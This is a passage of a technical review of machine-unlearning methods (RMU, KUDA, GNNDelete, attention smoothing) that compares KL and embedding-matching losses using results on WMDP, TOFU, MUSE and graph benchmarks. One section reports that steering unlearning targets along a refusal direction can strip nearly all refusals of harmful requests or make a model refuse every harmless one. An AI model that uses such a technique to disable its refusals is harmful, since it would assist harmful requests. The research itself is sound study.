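On three of the four models, plain RMU was hardly better than doing nothing. The exception was Mistral 7B, and much of the original work on RMU used Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral. This suggests that the usual settings for c, α and the layer don't carry over well to other models. Li and colleagues needed c = 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral, so a wider search might have improved RMU's results here.

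The last column shows the method Atil and colleagues propose. It replaces squared error with one minus the cosine similarity between the student's embedding and its target, in both the forget and retain terms. It also adjusts α during training, so the table doesn't show which change helped.

A cosine ignores length, so c cancels out of the formula. This is compatible with the finding that RMU works by making embeddings longer, provided that the later layers rescale their input. Those layers then respond mainly to the direction of the whole vector. Adding a long vector is one way to change that direction, while a cosine loss trains for the change directly. In the example above, adding the long vector turned the rescaled embedding from pointing along the fact to pointing along u.

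### KUDA: turning away from the old embedding

KUDA, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, introduced, has no target vector. Its forget term only pushes the student's embedding away from the original direction:

Loss_forget = −(2/β) · log σ( β · (1 − cos) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the student's embedding and the original model's, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This β is unrelated to the one in Adaptive RMU. The retain term is still a squared penalty on any change from the original embedding.

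The loss keeps falling until the cosine between the new and old embeddings reaches −1, where they point in opposite directions, although Fang and colleagues describe the aim as lowering the cosine from 1 to 0, which would put them at right angles. β affects how strongly the loss lowers the cosine. The slope of the loss with respect to the cosine starts at 1, but by the time the cosine reaches 0, the slope has dropped to 0.95 with β = 0.1 and to 0.24 with β = 2.

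The student starts as a copy of the original, so the cosine is at its maximum, and a small change to the embedding has no first-order effect on it. The forget gradient is therefore zero at the first step, as it is in SCRUB, and so is the retain gradient. In exact arithmetic, the student would never change. Presumably, rounding errors make the gradients nonzero and allow training to start.

KUDA also differs from RMU in how it chooses what to update:

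1. Give the original model a factual statement, and add noise to the input until the model can no longer complete it correctly.
2. Restore the clean output of one component at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Fang and colleagues do this once per model, on 1,000 statements.
3. Choose a run of neighbouring layers whose MLP blocks matter most in this test, and update only the last matrix in each block.
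4. Remove the parts of each gradient that would noticeably change the block's output on retain data.

The last step limits how much the update Δw changes the matrix's outputs for retain inputs. If x is a retain input and x·Δw = 0, the output for x stays the same. Enforcing this strictly would also block much of the forgetting, because forget and retain inputs overlap, so KUDA allows updates that change the outputs for retain inputs only slightly.

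These results are on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. "Privacy" is the distance between the unlearned model's score in the membership inference test and the retrained model's.

| Model | Copying | Forget questions | Privacy | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.4 | 99.8 | 55.0 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 54.7 |
| RMU | 18.1 | 32.3 | 93.8 | 39.0 |
| KUDA | 8.7 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 53.1 |

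KUDA kept nearly all the retained knowledge, while RMU lost about 16 points. Fang and colleagues treat any forget score below the retrained model's as complete forgetting. Matching the retrained model is a stricter standard, and KUDA scored far below the 33.3 that a model that never saw the articles still gets on questions about them. RMU came very close to the retrained model on copying and questions, but the privacy test detected its training data almost as easily as the original model's. The comparison doesn't show whether KUDA retained more because of the cosine loss, the choice of layers or the gradient filter.

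### GNNDelete: matching the two ends of a deleted link

Embedding matching for graph networks is older than RMU. GNNDelete (2023) deletes links, nodes or their features from a trained network. It freezes the network's weights and learns a small extra matrix for each layer, as Zitnik Lab's *General Strategy for Unlearning in Graph Neural Networks* explains. On a large knowledge graph, retraining took 12.3 times as long as deletion.

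Suppose Alice and Bob ask a social network to forget that they were friends. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Unlink to Unlearn*, write GNNDelete's loss at each layer as

Loss = λ · MSE( [h′_u ; h′_v], [h_p ; h_q] ) + (1 − λ) · MSE( h′_w, h_w )

The nodes u and v are Alice and Bob, p and q are two nodes chosen at random, and [ ; ] joins two vectors end to end. The embeddings h come from the original network, and h′ are the new ones. The first term therefore makes Alice and Bob's embeddings resemble those of a random pair of nodes. The second term keeps the embeddings of all nodes w in the neighbourhood of the deleted link close to their originals. GNNDelete's reported results use λ = 0.5.

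Tan and colleagues found that this erases too much. When they deleted 5% of the links in a graph, the predicted probability fell for 92.4% of the links that should have stayed. On the CoraFull citation network, they measured how reliably each model ranked real links above false ones, where 1 is perfect. A retrained model scored 0.967 and GNNDelete scored 0.922. Without the first term, GNNDelete also scored 0.967.

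They blame the random pairs for adding noise that spreads to neighbouring nodes. Another, more direct cause is that each embedding represents a person rather than a friendship, so moving it affects all of that person's links. Suppose the network predicts a link by applying σ to the dot product of two embeddings to get a probability. Alice and Bob are both at (2, 0), and Carol, another of Alice's friends, is at (1.5, 0.5). The random pair is at (0, 2) and (0, −2).

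| Link | Original probability | After matching the random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 98% | 2% |
| Alice and Carol | 95% | 73% |

The model gets worse at predicting the friendship with Carol even if the second term keeps Carol's embedding unchanged. If that term also covers Alice, it pulls Alice's embedding back towards (2, 0), which conflicts with the first term.

Tan and colleagues suggest dropping both terms and just removing the deleted links from the network's input graph. This needs no training and scored 0.965 on CoraFull. It works because links mainly determine which nodes' features the network combines. But whatever the network learned from the deleted links remains in its weights, and the experiments never deleted more than 5% of the links at once.

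### How much information does a random target contain?

RMU's target, unlike the other "random" targets, is a constant, so an embedding that matched it perfectly would contain no information about the input.

An untrained teacher has random weights, but its embeddings still depend on the input. Suppose its first layer multiplies a photo x by a random matrix R. Two photos x and x′ get the same result only if R(x − x′) = 0, which almost never happens when the layer is wide. Photos of BMWs and garbage trucks therefore get different embeddings, even though the teacher has not learned either label. Somebody could train a new output head on these embeddings and get a classifier that does better than chance.

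The same untrained teacher gives the student a different target under each loss. With KL, the student matches the teacher's nearly uniform outputs, so it learns to give almost the same answer for every photo. With MSE on embeddings, it learns to give each forget photo its own arbitrary vector. These vectors may partly explain the traces that *RULER* found in a student of an untrained teacher, though that test can't separate their effect from knowledge the student never lost.

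In a graph network, an untrained teacher can reveal the deleted link. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, so linked nodes tend to get similar embeddings whatever the weights are. The teacher's embeddings will therefore show signs of the deleted link unless that link is also missing from the teacher's input.

GNNDelete's random pairs are also a poor target because, as Tan and colleagues point out, friends usually resemble each other. A network retrained without the link between Alice and Bob would often still predict that they know each other, because they went to the same school or share other friends. Two random strangers, a target that Sinha and colleagues also tried, usually lack that similarity. The neighbourhood term has the opposite fault, because its targets come from the original graph and still carry information about the deleted link.

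It also matters whether the random target changes during training, because squared error against a changing target is smallest at the target's average. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with targets made by adding a random vector to the original embedding. With one fixed vector, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, the random vectors averaged to zero, so the average target was the original embedding. Accuracy then fell only to 53.1%, and the student's embeddings hardly moved (their cosine similarity with the original ones was 0.98).

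### What if the target direction means something?

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing embeddings without regard to which features carry the knowledge. A more selective target has its own risks, because some directions in a language model's embeddings correspond to concepts such as truth or refusal. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when the target lies in one of those directions:

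target = h(original) + c · v

Here v is the direction for a concept. They found it by training a simple linear classifier to tell two groups of prompts apart by their embeddings, for example true and false answers. The forget set was still text on biology and hacking. They then tested the students on tasks that had nothing to do with either:

| Direction | Model | What the test counts | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
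|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Zephyr-7B | Correct answers to trick questions | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Positive sentiment | Zephyr-7B | Negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
| Refusal | Llama 3 8B | Harmless requests refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Naming capitals | Zephyr-7B | Correct capitals, with no instruction to name them | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |

All four students with a concept direction also forgot, with accuracy between 26% and 32% on the hazardous questions. The side effects appeared even though the test prompts contain no hazardous material. The retain set was Wikitext, which doesn't look much like film reviews or chat requests, so the forget term probably affected any input that the retain set didn't cover.

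The target can also be an embedding with a concept removed. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the forget embeddings, Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer who used that target to remove weapons knowledge would get a model that helps with almost any other harmful request.

Random directions are usually safer because they are unlikely to align closely with any given concept. If u is equally likely to point in any direction in d dimensions, the probability that its cosine with a given concept exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). For Zephyr's 4,096-dimensional embeddings and ε = 0.1, that is less than three in a billion.

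RMU's random vectors don't satisfy the assumption, however, because their entries are all positive. The vectors therefore cluster around the direction in which all entries are equal, and two separate draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If a concept lay near that direction, every draw would partly align with it. Random directions can also do damage without matching any concept. In one sentiment experiment, a Mistral model trained with a random direction gave an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of the positive reviews.

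### When does a matched embedding guarantee a matched output?

Fang and colleagues write that embeddings have no direct mapping to outputs. In both RMU and KUDA there is one, because the layers after the matched one don't change. As Dang, Pham and colleagues write it, the output is

logits = W · g( h )

where h stands for the embeddings at the matched layer, g for all the later layers and W for the output head. If the student and teacher share g and W, and their embeddings are equal, their output probabilities must be equal too. The KL divergence is then exactly zero, although the loss never looked at an output.

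This is the case on the retain set, where the teacher is the original model. The later layers stay the same almost automatically because a loss computed at layer 7 has no gradient on the weights above it. Only weight decay or an additional loss at a later layer could change them.

The embeddings have to match at every position in the text. Later layers combine information from earlier positions, so matching only the last position, or the average over all positions, does not guarantee that the outputs will match.

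The match also has to be very close. Let d be the difference between the two models' embeddings, taken over all positions. If the later layers and the head enlarge such a difference by at most a factor L, then at any one position

KL(teacher || student) ≤ L² · ‖d‖² / 4

L can be large when many layers remain, so a small MSE at an early layer can still come with a noticeable change in the output. The guarantee also covers only texts on which the embeddings match. A harmless prompt that shares vocabulary with the forget set may get a very different embedding.

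On the forget set, matching embeddings usually doesn't guarantee matching output probabilities. RMU's random vector has no output probabilities for the student to match, so the output is whatever g and W produce from it. An untrained teacher does have output probabilities, but its later layers are random while the student's are trained. If the two match at layer 7, the student's later layers receive a kind of vector that didn't occur in training, and nothing makes their output uniform. Matching every layer also matches the final embedding, but the student's head still differs from the teacher's, so their output probabilities can differ.

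GNNDelete comes closer to a guarantee when a graph network scores links with a fixed formula such as the dot product, because there is no head that could differ. If the final embeddings of Alice and Bob equal those of the random pair, the network gives their friendship exactly the probability it gave the two strangers. A match at an earlier layer wouldn't be enough, because the next layer would mix in the embeddings of Alice's and Bob's own neighbours.

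## Which loss forgets better when both are tried on the same task?

Sinha and colleagues compared KL on outputs with MSE on embeddings in a graph network, and neither loss was clearly better. The KL student seems to have forgotten too much, because the deleted links looked much less like training data in that model than in the retrained one. The MSE students were closer to the retrained model, but they were also close to a model that had forgotten nothing. Attention Smoothing Unlearning, a language-model method, also has KL and MSE versions, but its developers tested them on different benchmarks.

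### The preserver and the destroyer

The task in Sinha and colleagues' experiment is link prediction. The network uses the embeddings of two nodes to estimate the probability that they are linked. The paper calls the retain teacher the preserver and the forget teacher the destroyer. If Alice and Bob ask the network to forget their friendship, the three strategies give the student these targets:

- **KL, untrained destroyer:** the probability that a network with random weights gives to the link. If its random embeddings are short, this is probably around 50%.
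- **MSE, untrained destroyer:** the embeddings that the random network gives Alice and Bob at every layer.
- **MSE, unconnected nodes:** the embeddings that the trained network gives two people who aren't linked.

KL sets a target only for the friendship. Both MSE strategies, like GNNDelete, set targets for the two people, so they can also disturb Alice's other friendships. In the experiment, every deleted link was within two steps of retained links, so the two MSE terms probably often pulled the same embedding in different directions and left it somewhere in between.

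### What did the experiment find?

Sinha and colleagues used DBLP, a graph of about 17,000 nodes and 100,000 links drawn from a computer science bibliography. They unlearned 2.5% of the links from a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph network, and set α = 0.5 for every strategy.

| Model | Retain AUC | Forget AUC | Membership ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.964 ± 0.003 | 0.506 ± 0.013 | 1.255 ± 0.207 | 5,813 |
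| KL, untrained destroyer | 0.958 ± 0.009 | 0.501 ± 0.103 | 2.531 ± 0.163 | 2,573 |
| MSE, untrained destroyer | 0.967 ± 0.012 | 0.507 ± 0.013 | 1.142 ± 0.152 | 2,202 |
| MSE, unconnected nodes | 0.967 ± 0.015 | 0.507 ± 0.019 | 1.138 ± 0.108 | 1,691 |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random item from one group above a random item from another. The retain AUC measures how well the model predicts the links it should keep. The forget AUC compares retained links with deleted ones, so 0.5 means the model ranks the two groups equally.

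A membership inference attack estimates the probability that the deleted links were in the training data. The membership ratio is the estimate before unlearning divided by the estimate afterwards. If the estimate were 80% before unlearning, the ratios in the table would mean a drop to 64% for the retrained model, 32% for KL and about 70% for either version of MSE.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that matching embeddings preserves more of the graph's structure, which would explain the slightly better AUCs. They think it also keeps more information about the deleted links, since the membership ratios are lower. They prefer KL for privacy and use it for their main results. They say the last strategy is fast because it uses one trained model as both preserver and destroyer.

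### Are the AUC differences real?

The AUCs are too close to support the first conclusion. KL's retain AUC is 0.009 below that of the MSE strategies, which is no more than the reported spread for any of the three students. Another table in the same paper lists the KL strategy at 0.969 after deleting 2.5% of DBLP's links, compared with 0.958 here. That difference of 0.011 is larger than the one between the losses, although the deleted links may have been chosen differently in the two tables.

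Training settings have much larger effects than the choice of loss. When Sinha and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005, the retain AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.853. The ablation doesn't tune each loss separately, so a different learning rate could easily reverse the ranking of the losses.

The forget AUC is even less informative. The original model trained on both the deleted and retained links, so it should also score about 0.5 before unlearning. A badly damaged model can score about 0.5 too. For example, at a learning rate of 1, the retain AUC was only 0.720, but the forget AUC was 0.517, close to the retrained model's. Sinha and colleagues warn that AUC may be unreliable for testing unlearning.

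The spread of the forget AUC may matter more than its average, because a developer who unlearns a model once gets the result of only one run. The spread for KL was 0.103, about eight times that for MSE with the same destroyer. Some KL runs probably ranked the deleted links well below the retained ones, and others well above.

### Did the MSE students forget anything?

Without unlearning, the membership ratio would be 1. Retraining raised it by 0.255, and the two MSE strategies raised it by about 0.14, a little over half as much. KL raised it by 1.531, six times as much as retraining.

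MSE therefore did better by the standard of closeness to the retrained model. However, the first MSE strategy's ratio of 1.142 has a spread of 0.152, so it is hard to distinguish from 1. The MSE students might have unlearned about the right amount or barely changed.

GNNDelete gives some reason to suspect the second. It also uses MSE, equal weights on its two terms and targets taken from other pairs of nodes, but its forget AUC was 24.2 points from the retrained model's. It ranked deleted links far below retained ones, while the MSE student with unconnected nodes ranked them almost equally. Sinha and colleagues copied GNNDelete's results from its own paper. MSE can clearly lower the ranking of deleted links much more than it did in this ablation. One possible reason for the difference is that α = 0.5 doesn't give the forget term the same influence under every loss or training method.

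A fairer comparison would, for each loss, try several values of α and pick the student whose membership ratio is closest to the retrained model's. The better loss for this task would be the one whose student has the higher retain AUC.

The choice of links also made the test easy. Deleting 2.5% of the links hardly changed even the retrained model. Ding, Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* that random deletions mostly select easy cases. They measure how strongly a network has memorised a node by leaving the node out of training and checking how much the predictions for it and its neighbours change. Most nodes score low, and a few score very high.

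On Cora, a small citation network, the methods Ding and colleagues tested came close to retraining on the 10% of nodes that were easiest to unlearn. On the hardest 10%, performance fell by more than 40%, because the models still predicted the deleted nodes' labels correctly. These tests classified nodes rather than predicting links, but a similar problem probably affects links. If Alice has 200 friends, deleting her link to Bob removes very little of the model's information about her, but if she has only two, it removes much of it. Ding and colleagues rate a link as harder to unlearn when its two nodes are strongly memorised and have few other links. Testing on such links in DBLP might show a much clearer difference between KL and MSE.

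MSE may have an advantage when whole nodes are deleted. After deleting 100 nodes from DBLP, Sinha and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.938 for GNNDelete, which uses MSE, and 0.973 for the retrained model. They suggest that preserving the embeddings of the surrounding nodes works better for node deletion. But GNNDelete also trains different weights, so its higher AUC can't be attributed to MSE alone.

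### Why is KL's membership ratio so high?

The KL student's target was too low for the deleted links. A network retrained without those links would still predict many of them, so a student that copies an untrained network will be less confident about them than the retrained network.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If the student had lowered the deleted links to about 50% and left the retained ones at, say, 90%, it would rank nearly every retained link above every deleted one. The forget AUC would be close to 1, whereas KL's average was 0.501. The student may have become less confident about all links, including the retained ones. That would reduce the attack's estimates without changing any rankings, so both AUCs would stay the same. Running the attack on the retained links would test this, but Sinha and colleagues report it only for the deleted ones.

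The size of the overshoot also depends on the architecture. KL's ratio was 1.715 for a graph attention network, compared with 1.223 for the retrained model. It was 8.485 for a graph isomorphism network, compared with 1.200. If the attack on the graph isomorphism network had started at 80%, the KL student would have reduced it to 9% and retraining to 67%. Sinha and colleagues count the higher ratio as better privacy.

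### Can too much forgetting reveal a deletion?

A low membership estimate protects a deleted link only if attackers take it at face value. As with the forgotten rocket photos, an unusually low score can reveal the deletion. If an attack's membership estimates are about 60% for links the model never saw and about 10% for deleted links, an attacker who knows this can look for the low scores.

Attackers can identify deleted nodes more easily if they have copies of the network from before and after unlearning. *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) describes how they can compare each node's two embeddings and guess that the nodes that changed most are the deleted ones. The paper's own unlearning method spreads its changes fairly evenly over all nodes, so the deleted ones don't stand out.

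An attacker may not need the earlier copy. In *Imprint of the Forgotten*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attack to recognise the patterns that deleted data leave in a network after unlearning. Across four real-world datasets, the attack could tell deleted data from ordinary test data. Older membership attacks are poor at this because they mainly look for signs of overfitting, such as very high confidence.

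Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that a forget loss can itself make deleted links easier to detect. In their CoraFull experiment, they ran a membership attack on each model and measured its success by AUC, where guessing would get 0.5.

| Model | Attack AUC | Link prediction AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.580 | 0.967 |
| GNNDelete | 0.712 | 0.922 |
| GNNDelete without its forget term | 0.531 | 0.967 |
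| Gradient ascent | 0.500 | 0.563 |

Adding the forget term raised the attack's AUC from 0.531 to 0.712, well above its AUC on the retrained model. The attack's AUC was also higher on GNNDelete than on the retrained model in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and architecture that Tan and colleagues tested. GNNDelete uses MSE, so this risk isn't specific to KL.

After gradient ascent, the attack did no better than guessing, but only because the model had lost most of its ability to predict links. The weakest attack result therefore isn't always the best one. KL's high membership ratio on DBLP probably reflects much milder damage, if any, since the KL student still predicted retained links well.

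### Attention smoothing: one kind of teacher, two losses

In a language model, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, build a forget teacher by changing the original model's attention. Attention is how a language model brings information from earlier tokens into the current position. It gives each token a weight, then averages their vectors using those weights. The weights come from a softmax, and the teacher adds a temperature τ to it:

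Attention = softmax( QKᵀ / (τ·√d) ) · V

Q and K are matrices that determine the scores between positions, V contains the vectors to average, and d is the number of entries in each row of K. Setting τ = 1 gives the original model. The temperature τ flattens the attention weights inside the model, unlike the temperature T in the KL loss, which flattens the output probabilities.

Suppose the model is about to write Hina Ameen's birthplace, and its attention scores are 6 for "Ameen", 2 for "born" and 1 for "in". Raising τ from 1 to 2.3, the value used for TOFU, cuts the weight on "Ameen" from 97.6% to 77.6%, while "born" gets 13.6% and "in" gets 8.8%. This happens in every layer, so the name contributes less and less to the prediction, and the teacher becomes less likely to write "Karachi".

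Zare Zade and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the words in TOFU's answers as factual or grammatical, then measured the teacher's error on each kind. As τ rose, the error rose much faster for factual words than for grammatical ones. Smoothing a single layer had the largest effect between layers 3 and 8, and smoothing only layers 6 to 8 produced a teacher that worked almost as well as one with all layers smoothed.

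Students trained with smoothing temperatures from τ = 2.0 to 2.8 had similar scores, but above τ = 4 the teacher almost always produced gibberish. The paper includes a proof that some range of temperatures removes facts while preserving grammar. However, the proof requires facts to fail at a lower temperature than grammar does, which its assumptions don't guarantee.

### How well does the KL version forget?

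The KL version uses forward KL to train the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the forget set. These results are for students also trained with a KL retain term. When the task was to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, the forgetting score rose from 3.2 to 78.2, while the utility score fell from 75.9 to 73.3. When asked for an author born in Astana in 1952, the student invented one called Yevgeny Grinch instead of giving the correct answer, Nikolai Abilov.

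The same experiments include a method with the same form of KL loss, the same kind of retain term and the same weight on forgetting, but with equal probability for every token as its target. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the target:

| Target | Probability of forgotten answers | Overlap with forgotten answers | Word variety | Forgetting score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 44.3 | 73.8 |
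| Smoothed attention | 13.2% | 34.6% | 76.6% | 78.2 | 73.3 |

The uniform target removed more of the answers, but students trained on it wrote very repetitive text. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean that includes word variety, so a low value for any one component lowers the whole score. Smoothed attention therefore scored higher because its students wrote more varied text, even though they retained more of the answers. Their behavior may still be closer to a retrained model's, but the comparison doesn't include one.

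There is a retrained model for comparison on MUSE, which has one collection of news articles and one of books:

| Data and model | Copying | Forget questions | Privacy | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −99.8 | 55.5 |
| News, retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 0 | 56.0 |
| News, KL student | 8.8 | 46.8 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Books, original | 99.7 | 47.1 | −57.3 | 69.1 |
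| Books, retrained | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0 | 68.7 |
| Books, KL student | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0 | 62.5 |

A large positive privacy score means too much forgetting, and a large negative one means too little. On News, the articles the student was meant to forget looked less familiar to it than articles that neither it nor the retrained model had seen. The student also copied less than half as much as the retrained model, so it had forgotten too much of the wording. But it answered questions about the articles it was meant to forget better than the retrained model, which means it had forgotten too little of their content.

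On Books, the attack still worked almost as well as on the original model. The forget loss had a weight of 0.3 for the News student and 0.001 for the Books student. The students also started from different models, so the weights may not fully explain the difference in results. Even so, a KL student can overshoot in one case and fall short in another, so the high ratio on DBLP may be partly due to the settings used.

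### How well does the MSE version forget?

The MSE version matches the teacher's embeddings at layer 7 instead of its output probabilities, and updates only the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 7. Zare Zade and colleagues tested it on the hazardous-knowledge questions of WMDP, where guessing gets 25%:

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.3% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
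| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, smoothed attention | 32.1% | 31.7% | 57.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 65.1% | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 30.7% | 32.3% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B, smoothed attention | 31.5% | 29.5% | 57.2% |

These results can't be compared with those of the KL version. Zare Zade and colleagues tested KL on TOFU, MUSE and a set of questions about real people, and MSE only on WMDP. The two versions also train different weights. WMDP is multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether the MSE student writes sensible replies, which are the KL version's main advantage over a uniform target.

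Smoothed attention produced about as much forgetting as RMU, although its target probably has a norm no larger than an ordinary embedding's. It may not need RMU's large-norm target because the smoothed teacher has already lost some of the information that the later layers need.

The same teacher could provide a much cleaner test of KL against MSE if it smoothed attention only in layers 5 to 7. It currently smooths attention in every layer, while the student's later layers use normal attention, so their outputs would differ even if the MSE student matched the teacher perfectly at layer 7. With the change, the teacher's later layers would be identical to the student's. A student that matched the teacher's layer-7 embeddings at every position would then match its outputs too, so the two losses would not have inherently different targets.

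A developer could train one student with each loss on TOFU, updating the same parameters and tuning the forget weight separately for each. The success of smoothing only layers 6 to 8 suggests that such a teacher would work. Any remaining difference would come mostly from how the two losses reach the target and where they leave errors, rather than from the choice of teacher.

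## Which loss better protects what should be kept?

KL to the original model's outputs has the best record as a retain loss, but its lead over ordinary training on the retained answers is small, and it sometimes does worse. Embedding MSE has been tested much less. The choice of forget loss usually affects retained abilities more than the choice of retain loss does. Performance tends to drop most on items close to the forget set, and average scores rarely show this drop.

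### What does each anchor hold in place?

A retain loss pulls the student back when the forget loss moves it. *GRIP* (2026) uses three kinds in its comparisons. Cross-entropy trains the student to predict the correct answers in the retain set. The other two, KL on outputs and squared error on embeddings, keep the student close to the original model.

Suppose a retained text reads "She moved to Paris", and the original model gave Paris 60%, London 30% and Rome 10%. Here are three possible students:

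| Paris, London, Rome | Cross-entropy | KL(original \|\| student) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 90%, 7.5%, 2.5% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next word. It is the same for the first two students and lowest for the third, which has the highest KL divergence. Its gradient is also nonzero from the first step, so it trains the student on the retain set even if the forget loss has done no harm yet. That extra training may repair damage, but it may also make the student overconfident on those texts.

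With KL, the probabilities of the other tokens matter too. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses forward KL, which penalises the student for giving a low probability to tokens that the original model gave a high probability. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) puts the student first in its KL formula, but the order makes little difference while the student is close to the original.

KL still lets the embeddings drift in directions that hardly affect the outputs. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) proved that when an unlearned model matches a retrained model's outputs but not its features, one gradient step on the output heads can be enough to make the outputs diverge. A student with zero KL divergence from the original might therefore respond differently than the original would to fine-tuning on a new task.

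Embedding MSE prevents that drift at the layers it covers. If it covers only layer 7, the layers above can still change, unless the method freezes them, as RMU does. Embedding MSE can also constrain the student too much. Dolgova and colleagues proved that deleting even a tiny fraction of the data can lead retraining to select quite different features. A student tied to the original embeddings would have trouble learning those features.

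All three anchors act only on the retain set. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* argues that adding a cross-entropy or KL term can't prevent general damage, because no retain set covers everything the original model knows.

### What does each anchor cost?

Cross-entropy needs only the student and the retained texts. KL and MSE also need the original model's outputs or embeddings, which a developer can compute during training or store beforehand.

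A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. Running it adds roughly a third to the computation on retained texts, since a training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. If training updates only small add-on matrices in the student (LoRA), switching them off gives back the original model, so a second copy is unnecessary.

For Llama 2 7B, storing targets for a million tokens would take about 64 GB for full output probabilities, 8 GB for one layer's embeddings, and 260 GB for all 32 layers. Storing only the probabilities of the most likely tokens would make the KL targets much smaller. An anchor at layer 7 also saves computation, because both models can stop there when they process a retained text.

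### What happens when only the retain loss changes?

Zare Zade and colleagues paired six forget losses with both cross-entropy and KL on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each fictional author. Developers first train a model until it has memorised all the answers, then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

The utility score covers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Like the forgetting score, it is a harmonic mean of measures such as word overlap and answer probability, so a single measure at zero brings the whole score to zero. The original model's utility was 75.85. These are the results after forgetting 20 authors, or 10%:

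| Forget loss | Utility, cross-entropy | Utility, KL | Forgetting, cross-entropy | Forgetting, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 50.29 | 54.38 | 0.01 | 11.17 |
| NPO | 56.58 | 57.00 | 73.04 | 70.37 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.31 | 74.44 |
| "I don't know" answers | 5.26 | 7.52 | 58.80 | 59.06 |
| Uniform target | 73.36 | 73.84 | 45.95 | 44.29 |
| Smoothed attention | 73.82 | 73.27 | 78.72 | 78.16 |

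(DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer.)

Utility ranges from 0 to about 74 depending on the forget loss, while changing the anchor moves it by at most 4 points. Over all three task sizes, KL had the higher utility in 11 of the 18 pairs and cross-entropy in 4, with 3 ties. Outside gradient ascent, no pair differed by more than 2.3 points. Gradient ascent is erratic. With 10 authors to forget, utility was 29.25 with cross-entropy and 20.13 with KL, both lower than with 20 authors. Another run might well put KL ahead.

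TOFU may also be a poor benchmark for comparing these anchors. The original model has memorised the retained answers, so it probably gives nearly every correct next word a probability close to 100%. The KL target would then be almost the same as the correct answer, and the two losses would have nearly the same gradient.

The anchors differed more on MUSE, though the students often differed in how much they forgot. With smoothed attention on the news articles, the KL student scored 52.2 on the retain questions and the cross-entropy student 46.2. Their scores on the forget questions were similar, at 46.8 and 48.0, so KL fairly clearly did better here. With SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, the KL student scored 68.1 on the books and the cross-entropy student 51.6. But that KL student also answered questions about the books it was meant to forget almost as well as the original model, so it had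 unlearned less of their content.

In a test on real people, KL preserved knowledge of people similar to the forgotten ones better than cross-entropy did, with all four forget losses that were tested with both. But with three of the four, KL did worse on general benchmarks, sometimes only slightly. With gradient ascent, the score for knowledge of similar people was 43.7 with KL and 21.8 with cross-entropy, while the benchmark average was 38.7 with KL and 44.2 with cross-entropy.

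The forget loss matters so much partly because it can damage ordinary language directly. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied six methods, including gradient ascent and NPO with each of these anchors. They trace general damage to forget losses that penalise every token, including common words. The anchor then has to restore those words using only the retained texts, while the forget loss keeps lowering their probability. The anchor has much less to repair when the forget loss doesn't penalise common words.

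### Has anyone tested embedding MSE under the same conditions?

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) has the closest test. It keeps NPO as the forget loss and compares cross-entropy, KL and an anchor on embeddings, using gradients to estimate whether each helps or harms performance on retained data. Cross-entropy and KL both helped, but KL helped more, and the embedding anchor's effect was unstable, so the paper recommends KL as the default.

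This is some evidence against embedding MSE, but it compares the effects of gradients during training, which may not predict how good the finished students are. NPO also works on the outputs and can change any layer. RMU combines its embedding anchor with a forget loss at the same layer and freezes everything above, which should suit the anchor better. A fuller test, which doesn't seem to exist yet, would fully train students with each of the three anchors, tune each anchor's weight separately, and compare the students at the same level of forgetting.

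### Why can a good average hide serious damage?

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that the gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one is often largest for examples close to the forget set. They call this localized collateral forgetting. When they made a network forget the digit 9, its accuracy fell further below the retrained model's on other digits whose embeddings were closer to those of the 9s.

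They derived the effect exactly for a simple case, gradient ascent on one deleted example in linear regression. For a retained example q and a deleted example f, the expected extra squared error compared with retraining is approximately

extra error ≈ C · σ² · (x_q · x_f)²

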